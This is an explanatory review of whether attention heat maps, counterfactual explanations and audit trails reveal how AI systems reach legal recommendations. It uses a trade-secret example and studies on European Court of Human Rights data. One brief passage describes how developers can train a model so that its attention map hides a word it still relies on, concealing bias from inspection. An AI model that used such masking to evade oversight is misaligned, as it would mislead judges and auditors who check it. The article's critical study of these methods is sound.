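# Attention visualisation, counterfactual explanation and audit trails as ways to inspect AI legal reasoning

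## What would the three tools show about a legal recommendation?

Lawyers and judges use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict how a court will decide a case, find statutes and earlier decisions, and draft recommendations or rulings. Early legal programs applied rules that people had written and a lawyer could read. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn numerical settings from large collections of text. Nobody can tell just by reading those settings why the system reached a particular result.

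Three kinds of tool might let a person inspect an AI system's legal recommendation. An attention visualisation marks the passages, precedents and doctrines that counted most. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the case that would have led to a different result. An audit trail is a dated record of what the system and its users did. To judge any of these tools, a reader needs to know how a lawyer would have reached the result without a machine.

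### From facts to result

Law schools teach a four-step scheme in which the lawyer identifies the disputed legal question (issue), finds the rules that govern it (rule), applies them to the facts (application) and states the outcome (conclusion). *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) uses the scheme but points out that it has no step for establishing the facts, although much of any trial goes into doing so from witnesses and documents. An AI tool that receives a finished statement of facts starts after that work is done.

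Courts apply a general rule to particular facts through doctrine, the settled tests and concepts for analysing a kind of question. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) sets out the doctrine for trade secrets in the United States. The information must have been a trade secret, meaning it was valuable and its owner kept it adequately secret. The defendant must also have misappropriated it, either by breaking a confidence or by improper means such as bribing an employee.

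Courts take their rules from legislation and, in many countries, from precedents, which are earlier decisions that a later court must follow or may be guided by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical judgment into the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result for the parties. Only the ruling binds later courts. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a lower court must follow a higher one even if it thinks the earlier decision was wrong. Continental European systems have no such formal rule, though Linna and Linna note that a consistent line of decisions from superior courts carries great weight there.

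No two cases are identical, so the argument is usually about which differences matter. A court follows a precedent when it applies the earlier ruling because the new case is the same in the relevant respects, and distinguishes it when it declines to follow it because of a relevant difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongfully gives trust property to someone who has not paid for it, and a court orders the recipient to return it. In a later case, the recipient has already used the property as security for a loan, and the court lets her keep it for that reason.

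To distinguish a precedent, a later court must make a ruling that keeps every condition of the old one, adds at least one more, and still produces the old result on the old facts. A court that faces a binding precedent must therefore either follow it or distinguish it. A recommendation that does not mention such a precedent is defective as legal reasoning, even if it favours the right side.

### A trade-secret dispute

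The running example is an invented dispute in which a company, the owner, sues a rival for using its trade secret. The owner had taken security measures, and the rival had signed a non-disclosure agreement. But the owner had disclosed the secret to outsiders. Two precedents, P1 and P2, bind the court.

| | Security measures (favours owner) | Non-disclosure agreement (favours owner) | Disclosed to outsiders (favours rival) | Product open to reverse engineering (favours rival) | Result |
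|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New case | yes | yes | yes | no | undecided |
| P1 | yes | no | yes | no | owner won |
| P2 | yes | no | yes | yes | owner lost |

The column headings are factors, the term researchers in AI and law use for recurring fact patterns that favour one side. They come from CATO, a 1990s program for teaching legal argument, which has 26 factors for trade-secret law, 13 favouring each side. The definitions are narrow. For example, the catalogue reproduced in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) has one factor for a product that people could reverse-engineer and another for a defendant who actually did so.

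With cases in this form, distinguishing becomes a calculation. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define a distinction as a factor that meets either of two conditions:

- the precedent has it, the new case lacks it, and it favours the side that won the precedent;
- the new case has it, the precedent lacks it, and it favours the side that lost the precedent.

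P1 yields no distinctions, because the new case has everything that helped the owner there and differs only in having a non-disclosure agreement, which strengthens the owner's position. P2 yields two distinctions. Its winner was helped by the product being open to reverse engineering, a factor missing from the new case, and its loser lacked the non-disclosure agreement that the new case has.

Counsel would argue it in three moves, which Bench-Capon describes as CATO's pattern. The owner's lawyer cites P1. The rival's lawyer cannot distinguish P1 and so answers with P2, a fair counterexample because it shares just as many factors with the new case. The owner's lawyer then distinguishes P2 on both grounds. Formal models of precedent reach the same end by another route. P1 established that security measures outweigh disclosure to outsiders, and a decision for the rival would contradict that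 preference. So the owner should win. (The example assumes that the parties do not contest the misappropriation itself. Real disputes are seldom so obliging.)

Finding the differences between cases is easier than weighing them. When Zhang and colleagues gave 253 pairs of invented cases to six language models, all six listed the distinctions without a mistake. The researchers then asked which distinctions were significant, meaning that one side could use them in its argument and the other side could not explain them away. The best model got the complete answer right 34 per cent of the time. Those models were from 2025, and the percentages are no guide to the ones in use at the end of 2026, but a person inspecting a recommendation should keep in mind that a model may list differences correctly and still misjudge which ones are significant.

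### Three kinds of system and who uses them

A classifier for legal outcome prediction takes a description of the facts and returns a predicted outcome with a probability, such as a 0.8 probability that the owner wins. It is trained on past cases and does not write an argument. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, calls this type of system predictive AI and notes that it performs poorly in situations unlike any in its historical data.

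Research assistants are built differently, and many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. For the trade-secret dispute, the output might be two paragraphs citing P1 and P2. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. They also sometimes cite authorities that do not exist.

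Drafting tools use the case file to produce a recommendation or a draft judgment for a judge to edit. The Rio de Janeiro State Court has ASSIS, which drafts decisions on request from the file and existing case law, and Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has Logos. A 2025 Brazilian resolution allows judges to use such drafts but requires that they review them and that the final reasoning remain human in substance as well as in form. Chinese courts have gone further, with a national system that Ferrari and colleagues describe as finding comparable cases, suggesting outcomes and generating draft judgments. They also report, relying on a forthcoming manuscript, that the national model FaXin alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation.

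American judges mostly use AI for research. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30 per cent, and judges preferred the tools inside established legal databases to general chatbots. According to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 1.8 per cent of judges in the survey used AI to draft orders, opinions or judgments for filing. These figures are rough, because only six appeal judges replied and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to answer. Practice is also changing. One magistrate judge in Florida told a conference in March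 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

*Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, reviewed 40 papers on explaining software that processes legal text and found that most dealt with classification, including outcome prediction. The survey of federal judges, however, asked about chatbots and research assistants. Much of the evidence on explanations therefore comes from systems unlike those available to these judges, and it can be applied to their tools only with caution.

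### What would appear on the screen

Suppose that a system recommends a win for the owner, and the judge opens each tool in turn.

The weight display would show the text of the new case with some sentences shaded, perhaps dark for the security measures and lighter for the disclosure to outsiders. Beside it might be a list of precedents with a score for each, P1 above P2, and a bar for each doctrine, such as whether the owner kept the information secret. Some displays take their scores from attention weights, the shares the model gives to different pieces of text when it combines information from them. Others use a separate attribution method, which scores each input by its contribution to the output, for example by deleting the input and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers dispute whether attention weights reliably show what a model relied on.

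A counterfactual explanation would be a sentence or two. In this dispute, it could read: "The recommendation would have favoured the rival if the rival had signed no agreement and competitors had been able to reverse-engineer the product." Those two changes turn the new case into P2, so the explanation fits the law. A shorter explanation, that the rival would have won without the agreement, would conflict with P1, because removing only the agreement leaves the facts of P1, where the owner won. A judge who knew the precedents would see at once that the system had made an error, even though its recommendation in this case was correct.

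The audit trail would record, in separate entries, the model version, the search terms and the documents retrieved, the draft, and the paragraph that the judge deleted twenty minutes later. Each entry would have a time and a name. The list of retrieved documents would show whether the search found P2, but not whether P2 affected the draft.

### Causes and reasons

An explanation can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what actually produced the output, or on its plausibility, which is how convincing a reader finds it, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse. Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI and Law*, also observe that a legal explanation aims to justify a decision by giving the legal reasons that support it, whereas an explanation in computer science is a causal account of how the system arrived at its output.

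All of these can differ in a single case. Suppose a classifier predicts a win for the owner, and the display highlights the security measures and puts P1 at the top. A trade-secrets lawyer would find that convincing. But suppose also that the owner's law firm appears in many of the winning cases the classifier was trained on. Deleting the firm's name from the file flips the prediction to the rival, while deleting the sentence on security measures changes nothing. The highlighting is then plausible but unfaithful. P1 is still a good justification for the result, since the owner ought to win, but the prediction is explained by the firm's name, which justifies nothing. The next time that firm brings a weak claim, the classifier is likely to favour it again.

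Researchers disagree about whether the second kind of account is needed when the first is sound. Most legal systems require judges to give reasons, but Richmond and colleagues looked at Germany, France, Denmark, the United Kingdom and European law and found that the standard does not require an exhaustive causal account of the decision. Resck and colleagues cite two earlier works which conclude that explanations of AI should likewise cover the legal outcome and not the machine's internal processes. Resck and colleagues themselves think both are necessary, because only an account of how the model works can show that it is free of bias.

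The law-firm example supports them. Even the best legal argument for the owner would not have revealed the firm's name. Human judges have hidden motives too, and their published reasons may not be the ones that moved them. But one judge's prejudice affects the cases before that judge, whereas a fault in a widely used system can recur in every court that uses it.

Researchers can look inside a model to some extent. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small open language models, which are the numbers the models compute while processing a passage. For each of CATO's 26 factors, the classifiers could tell almost without error which passages contained it. Information about factors such as reverse engineering or security measures is therefore present inside these models in a readable form. However, a program that only counted words and pairs of words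 did nearly as well on the same passages, so the signal may reflect the usual wording rather than the legal idea. The experiment also involved no decisions about who should win, so it does not show whether a model uses this information when it makes a recommendation.

### Four people who need an explanation

How faithful an explanation must be depends on what the reader needs to use it for. Linna and Linna hold that the parties, the appeal courts and the public must all be able to scrutinise each step of a judicial decision, but these readers want different things from an explanation.

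The litigant wants to know why the case was decided this way and whether there is anything to contest. If the rival in the trade-secret dispute loses, he will want to know which facts counted against him, in case one of them is false. He is often the worst placed to find out. In Ferrari and colleagues' account of FaXin, litigants see the final judgment but none of the data or algorithms that shaped it.

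The judge has to decide, usually with little time, whether to adopt the recommendation. She needs to know whether it is legally correct, including whether the system found both precedents, whether setting P2 aside was justified, and whether the cited passages exist. A convincing but unfaithful display is dangerous because it may lead her to skip these checks.

An appeal court asks whether the reasons in the judgment support the result. To answer that, it mostly needs the justification, and what caused the draft to come out as it did may not matter. Where the law requires the reasoning to be the judge's own, as in Brazil, the court may also want to know how much of the text came from the machine and what the judge changed.

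An auditor wants to know whether the system works as its operator claims, across thousands of cases and for all kinds of parties. To test this, she would rerun a thousand old files with the name of the law firm replaced in each, and count how many recommendations change. That count would be more useful to her than an account of why P1 outranks P2 in one dispute.

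## Do attention weights show which passages a legal model relied on?

The simplest way to shade the text of a case is to use the model's own attention weights. A model built on attention already computes them, and they are non-negative and add up to 1, so a program can convert them directly into lighter and darker colours. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights also show what the prediction depended on.

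### How a model computes the weights

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that combine information from different parts of a text through attention. Greco and Tagarelli (2023), in *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence*, a survey of these models in law, set out the calculation. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called a vector. From that vector it computes three more:

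- the query, which the model uses when it updates this token and compares it with the others;
- the key, which the model uses when it updates some other token and compares that one with this;
- the value, which is the content this token contributes to the result.

To update a token, the model compares its query with the key of every token by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. That gives one score per token. The model then divides each score by the square root of the length of the key vectors, because long vectors would otherwise produce extreme scores. In the original design the keys had 64 numbers, so the divisor was 8. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ into weights:

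weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The result is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With all the queries, keys and values stacked in the matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, the whole step fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the model has read the trade-secret dispute, and each of three passages counts as one token to keep the arithmetic short. Their scores after the division are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Each passage's value is a single number, positive if the passage favours the owner and negative if it favours the rival.

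| Passage | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | +1 |
| Non-disclosure agreement | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | +1 |
| Disclosure to outsiders | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | −1 |

A heat map would shade the security measures darkest. The step's output is 0.66 + 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.80, which favours the owner.

Exchanging the weights of the first two passages gives the agreement 0.66 and the security measures 0.24, but the output is still 0.80. The output is also 0.80 if the agreement gets 0.90 and the security measures get nothing. The two passages have the same value v, and since a·v + b·v = (a + b)·v, only the sum of their weights affects the output. The same holds for vectors of any length. A lawyer could therefore see three quite different heat maps for the same output. Two passages in a real file seldom have identical values, but if a statement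 of facts describes the same event twice, the values of the two descriptions can be nearly identical.

The weight also doesn't reflect the size of the value. If the value for the passage on security measures were 0, the passage would still have a weight of 0.66 and dark shading but would contribute nothing.

### From millions of weights to one picture

A transformer runs several versions of this step, called heads, in parallel. Each head computes queries, keys and values in its own way, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. The transformer also stacks these sets of heads in layers. The standard version of BERT, the transformer behind many legal classifiers, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 500 tokens, each head produces a 500 by 500 table of weights, which makes 36 million weights in all.

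A heat map has one shade per word, so its designer must decide which layer to use and whether to average the heads or pick one. The designer must also decide how to combine the weights of the words in a sentence, and adding them up favours long sentences. Different choices can produce different pictures from the same run of the model, and the viewer usually cannot tell which choices the designer made.

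Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. After the first layer, the vector at the position of the word "agreement" already contains information from the words around it, and after several layers it may contain a good deal from elsewhere in the file. A large weight in the tenth layer applies to this mixed vector, but the heat map colours the original word.

### The dispute of 2019

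The argument began with networks much simpler than BERT. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied bidirectional LSTMs with a single layer of attention on top. LSTMs are an older type of network, and the bidirectional kind reads a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a very different set of weights should lead to a different prediction.

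They compared attention with two such measures. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction would react to a tiny change in a word's input. The other was the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention agreed with the gradient at about 0.37 and with deletion at about 0.30. On newsgroup posts, the figures were mostly around 0.1. Agreement was much higher, about 0.65 on both, in a network that processed each word separately before weighing the words.

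Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights at random, which often left the prediction almost unchanged. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the classification score by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative film review, the original weights focused on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but both gave the review the same score of 0.01. There were exceptions, such as the task of identifying diabetic patients from hospital notes. A few telling words determined the prediction there, and moving the weight away from them did change it.

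Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of how much the weights reveal about the layer that uses them. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, and ran the rest of the network. In some of their models each weight belonged to a whole sentence, as it might in a legal display. On four collections of product reviews and questions, between 84 and 90 per cent of documents kept their label both when the researchers removed the sentence with the highest weight and when they removed a random one. When only one of the two removals changed the label, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights did carry information. But when they removed items one after another until the label changed, ordering the items by gradient often required fewer removals than ordering them by weight. They concluded that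 attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe guide.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that attention agreed poorly with the other measures, but rejected the experiments with alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced that component's output with new weights chosen separately for each text, and a trained network that would produce those weights might not exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one possible.

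Their own experiments first tested whether the network needed its learned attention weights. They gave every word the same weight and trained the network again. On newsgroup posts the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so shuffling the weights on that task could show little. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the original model's weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a rival network, which they had trained to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. The rival's weights also did far worse than the originals on film reviews, but did just as well on notes about anaemia.

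These results are compatible because they concern different claims. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights tend to pick out informative words, while Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map need not identify what a particular prediction depended on. In the trade-secret example, the map that stresses the security measures and the one that stresses the agreement both highlight legally relevant text, as Wiegreffe and Pinter would expect. But a judge could not learn from either map whether the recommendation would stay the same if the evidence of security measures were discredited.

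Later work showed that training strongly affects whether attention weights reveal what a network relies on. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a way for developers to hide this, by training a network to put less weight on chosen words while it demonstrably still relies on them. In the example of the classifier that favours a certain law firm, such training could remove the firm's name from the heat map without removing the bias. Training can also tie the output more closely to the weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tested a network that learned to fill in masked words as well as to classify. On newsgroup posts, this network and an ordinary one both scored about 91 with their learned weights. When the researchers made all the weights equal, the ordinary network lost about 10 points and the modified one lost 76. On news articles the two networks hardly differed,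 so the technique does not guarantee that the weights matter.

### What changes in a large language model

*The elephant in the interpretability room* also points out that the debate mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. The 2019 figures are therefore weak evidence about the systems lawyers use now. But the reasons behind those figures, such as interchangeable values and the mixing of words before attention weighs them, apply more strongly to models with many layers.

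A research assistant drafting two paragraphs about P1 and P2 computes new attention weights for every token it writes. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that is 1,024 sets of weights per token. They cover both the retrieved documents and the words the model has already written. If the model writes in its first sentence that P1 is binding, it may draw on that statement when writing the fourth and give little weight to the text of P1 itself. Attention covers only the text the model is processing, so the weights don't show the influence of a precedent that shaped the model during training but is absent from that text. Tracing that influence takes other methods.

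The softmax formula makes the weights of each head add up to 1, even when the text contains nothing that the head responds to. In many large language models, the surplus weight goes to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. A raw heat map might therefore make the opening word of a court file look decisive. The designer can leave out the first token and rescale the rest, but this is another adjustment that the viewer does not see.

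Attention weights can still serve as clues if a developer calibrates them against the effects of deleting text, which researchers call ablation. The developer runs the model many times with different passages missing and records how much less probable the original answer becomes. A statistical procedure then gives each attention head a coefficient so that the weights, taken together, predict those changes as well as possible. Heads whose weights track the measured effects count for a lot, and the others for little or nothing. After that, a single run is enough to estimate how much deleting each passage would change the answer's probability, and anyone can test an estimate by deleting the passage. The method needs access to the attention weights, which companies that sell language models as a service seldom provide.

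### Two tests that delete text

Deletion can also be used to grade a rationale, which is any set of highlighted passages, whatever method selected them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) uses two standard measures. Let p be the probability the classifier gives to the outcome it predicted from the full text.

Sufficiency asks whether the rationale alone supports the prediction:

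sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale only))

Comprehensiveness asks whether the prediction weakens when the rationale is gone:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

Both need a baseline, because a classifier gives some probability to an outcome even when the page is blank. Write S₀ for the sufficiency of a text in which every word is masked. The normalised versions are:

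normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − S₀)

Suppose a classifier gives the owner a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.75 on the highlighted passages alone, 0.60 on the text without them, and 0.50 on a blank page. Sufficiency is 0.85 and S₀ is 0.60, so normalised sufficiency is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. Comprehensiveness is 0.30, or 0.75 after normalisation.

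A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the file describes the security measures in three places and the display highlights only one, that passage may be enough for the prediction, yet removing it changes nothing because the other two remain. Both ways of measuring a rationale also require running the model on text unlike anything in its training data, either a file with passages removed or one reduced to scattered phrases, so part of the change in probability may come from the strangeness of the text.

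### Results on human rights cases

Namazov and colleagues applied these measures to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They first had to correct the data. Earlier collections had filed many cases under "no violation" that the Court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation. Other cases were mislabelled because the automatic search missed the wording the Court had used to find a violation. One widely used dataset from 2019 listed 5,263 cases without a violation, but only 1,143 were labelled correctly. A classifier trained on such data learns partly to recognise inadmissible applications, so a faithful heat map would highlight the features that distinguish them.

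For the new dataset the researchers downloaded the Court's database up to December 2025 and, with a lawyer's help, wrote filters to sort the cases. They ended up with 15,221 cases in which the Court found a violation and 1,573 in which it found none. They took an equal number of each and trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text. It reached an F1 score of 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops both when a classifier misses cases and when it raises false alarms.)

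They then compared eight ways of selecting passages with a baseline of random scores. Plain attention weights were among the eight, as were attention weights multiplied by their gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on the way from an empty input to the real one. The two methods of most interest to the researchers were ISR and MaRC. ISR tries out the simpler scoring methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. MaRC searches directly for a selection of text that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact. The results for seven of the entries were:

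| Selection method | Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1 on the passages alone (higher is better) | F1 without the passages (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
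| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Attention does no better than chance on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. But the classifier scores 0.73 when given only the passages attention selects, which is higher than with any other method and close to the 0.77 it scores on full texts. Attention also did best in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researchers masked the same share of top-ranked words for every method, retrained the classifier on the rest, and looked for the sharpest early drop in performance.

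These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness track the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, right or wrong, whereas F1 compares the predicted label with what the Court decided. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label and F1 stay the same, but the sufficiency score gets much worse. ROAR trains a new classifier, so it measures how much the masked words reveal about the outcome, which is not quite the same as how much the original classifier used them. Attention therefore did well where the test measured how informative the text was, and poorly where it measured how well attention explained the particular prediction. The dispute of 2019 had ended with roughly the same conclusion.

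MaRC's high scores should also be treated with caution, because the method searches for passages that are sufficient and comprehensive, and two of the columns measure those same properties. ISR has a similar advantage in comprehensiveness, where it does much better than in sufficiency. Neither method came first under ROAR.

### Attention from a statute to the facts

Attention may be more informative in a model with a simpler design. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that predicts which statutes are relevant from a description of a case. The text of each statute supplies the query and each sentence of the case supplies a key, so the sentences that best match the statute receive the most weight. The model averages the sentence vectors using these weights and decides from that average whether the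 statute applies. It has three attention heads per statute, and the explanation consists of the sentence each head weights most heavily, so a user sees at most three sentences for each statute.

These weights are easier to interpret than BERT's for two reasons. The model has only one layer of attention, so nobody has to choose between layers. A separate program also turns each sentence into a vector on its own, so information from different sentences has not mixed before the model weighs them. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed best with other measures in this kind of network.

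To test the explanations, Pawar and colleagues removed the top sentences for each statute the model had predicted and checked whether the model still predicted it. Then they kept only those sentences and checked again. These checks are yes-or-no versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Test cases | Predictions tested | Prediction lost without the top sentences | Prediction kept with only the top sentences |
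|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 sections of the penal code | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

In the Indian cases, removing at most three sentences from descriptions that averaged 57 sentences changed more than 40% of the predictions. Doing the same in the human rights cases usually left the prediction unchanged. Pawar and colleagues suspect this is because those descriptions are longer and contain repeated information. In those cases, a lawyer who deleted the highlighted sentences would usually have got the same recommendation, based on text that the display had not highlighted.

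The study did not run the same tests on randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to say how good its figures are. Random selections in the work of Namazov and colleagues reached 0.45 in comprehensiveness, which suggests that arbitrary deletions can have large effects. The 90.2 per cent may also be partly due to the task, because a model with only ten articles to choose from might predict the most common ones from almost any few sentences.

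Before training, the researchers noticed that many descriptions revealed the answer by naming the section under which the police had registered the offence. They masked every number in the data so the model could not use this. Without the masking, a heat map might have highlighted those sentences. It would have accurately shown what the model relied on, but it would have been useless because the facts of a new case do not come with the right section attached.

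### Lawyers as judges of the passages

Deletion tests measure faithfulness, but measuring plausibility requires a lawyer's judgement. Namazov and colleagues asked legal experts to assess ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. Expert A read the facts and marked the passages they thought supported the outcome. Expert B then received only the passages marked by Expert A, by ISR and by MaRC, and judged whether these passages supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one.

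The passages from ISR failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC in seven. Many were only fragments. In a dispute over a flat in Moscow, for example, ISR selected 25 snippets such as "sold the" and "on appeal", mixed with paragraph numbers and parts of dates. Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, in chronological order. Expert A's selection was shorter in total than MaRC's, at about 4,000 tokens against 5,200, and Expert B found it sufficient far more often.

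One person judged only ten cases, so the difference between nine failures and seven could easily be chance. Expert B also never assessed passages chosen by plain attention, so the result does not transfer to an ordinary attention heat map. It does show that a method can score highest on faithfulness and still produce something a lawyer cannot use. Part of the problem is presentation, since widening each snippet to the full sentence would have made the passages read better without making them more faithful. But the expert's verdict is also consistent with the classifier really responding to scraps of procedural wording, which the methods correctly identified.

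The researchers tried to replace Expert B with three openly available language models from 2024. The best agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71. Newer models may do better, but 30 sets of passages are too few to tell.

Lawyers also disagree with one another about which passages matter. In preparation for the study, a group of lawyers judged single passages from five cases, after several rounds of refining their guidelines. Their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for passages from MaRC and 0.53 for those from ISR, even though they rejected more than nine passages in ten. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) reports that Xu and colleagues (2023) asked experts which passages explained the outcome of a case, and found low agreement both between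 the experts and the models and among the experts. A heat map may therefore differ from one lawyer's selection no more than another lawyer's selection would. Rejecting the map because of that difference would require showing that it disagrees with lawyers more than they disagree with one another.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a different benchmark, the paragraphs of the facts that the Court itself refers to in its reasoning. An automatic search had found such references in 2,770 cases. For each article of the Convention, their version of LEGAL-BERT predicted one of three outcomes: the applicant claimed a violation and the Court found one, the applicant claimed one but the Court did not find it, or nobody claimed one. Instead of attention, they used integrated gradients and contrastive explanations, which are meant to identify the text that leads the model to predict one outcome rather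 than a specific other. The scores from both methods had almost no correlation with the Court's references (0.003 to 0.094, ignoring sign), so replacing attention with either method did not produce a map that resembles the Court's reasoning.

In one child custody case, for example, the Court found no breach of the right to a fair trial, and the model predicted this correctly. The paragraph ranked highest by the contrastive method described a document that the father had failed to submit, which counts against his claim, and the Court had referred to it too. The paragraph ranked second described the mother's refusal to cooperate, which counts in his favour. Both facts are relevant, and a reader would learn from them what the dispute was about, but little about why the model predicted no breach.

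A low correlation with the Court's references could mean that the scores do not reflect what the model relied on, or that the model does not reason like the Court. To examine the model itself, Staliūnaitė and colleagues altered its internal vectors so that a simple classifier could no longer detect a given legal concept in them, then checked whether the model's predictions got worse. They did this for 27 types of argument and legal concept that other researchers had annotated. The model's performance barely changed for most of them, and no change was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the model does not reliably base its predictions on legal reasoning.

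The experiment supports that conclusion only in part. The largest fall in F1 was 0.26, which is not small on a scale from 0 to 1, and the annotated collections held just 373 and 735 cases, so the test could have missed a real effect. For many concepts, the simple classifier had detected little even before the erasure. The model also recognised only about one in ten of the claims that the Court rejected, and telling those apart from the successful ones is the part of the task that calls for legal judgment.

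### Attention that has to follow the law

If learned attention does not follow legal lines, a developer can force it to. Huang (2025), in *Integrating Attention Mapping and Legal Prior Knowledge for Interpretable Legal Reasoning*, proposes a transformer with a fixed table P of legal connections. The table records which provisions depend on one another and which facts belong to which legal element. The model computes its attention weights A as usual and then blends the two:

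A′ = λA + (1 − λ)P

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the table has no influence, and at 0 the table alone sets the weights. The model uses A′ both for the rest of its calculation and to draw the heat map.

For example, the classifier that relies on the law firm's name might itself assign weights of 0.10 to the security measures, 0.20 to the agreement and 0.70 to the name. The table assigns 0.50 to each of the first two and nothing to the name, because no doctrine connects a law firm with the existence of a trade secret. With λ at 0.2, the blended weights are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.14, so the heat map mainly highlights the passages a trade-secrets lawyer would emphasise.

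The change is partly real, because the model calculates with the new weights. If the name's value vector stayed the same, the name would contribute a fifth of what it did before at this step. But the contribution is the weight multiplied by the value, and training adjusts the values too. If the name's value vector becomes five times as long, its contribution returns to its original size while the map still shows 0.14. The name can also enter the vectors of neighbouring words in an earlier layer and affect the result through them, in which case the map shows its influence as theirs. The map is certain to look more legal whenever λ is below 1, because part of it is copied from the table. Only an experiment can show whether the model has become more legal.

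Huang's experiments do not establish whether attention weights show which passages the model relied on. On a task of sorting cases into legal categories, the new model had an accuracy of 0.895, compared with 0.878 for BERT. Huang did not run the same model without the table, so the gain may come from other differences between the two models. Huang also did not delete highlighted passages to see whether the predictions changed, and no lawyer assessed the maps, so the claim of better interpretability rests on the model's design.

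The table can also be wrong for the case at hand. In the dispute over trust property that the recipient had used as security for a loan, a table compiled before the decision would contain no link between the loan and the duty to return the property, so it would have reduced the weight on the one fact that decided the case. Distinguishing a precedent often depends on a fact not yet recognised as significant in earlier law, and a fixed table handles such facts worst.

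Three experiments would help to distinguish what the model relies on from what its attention maps show. The developer could train the same network with λ at 1 and compare its accuracy and maps with the original's. The developer could also scramble the table at random. If accuracy stays the same, the table's legal content does not contribute to it. The most direct check is to run the auditor's test, which changes the law firm's name in old files, once with the table and once without it.

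## Can a system show how much each precedent or doctrine counted?

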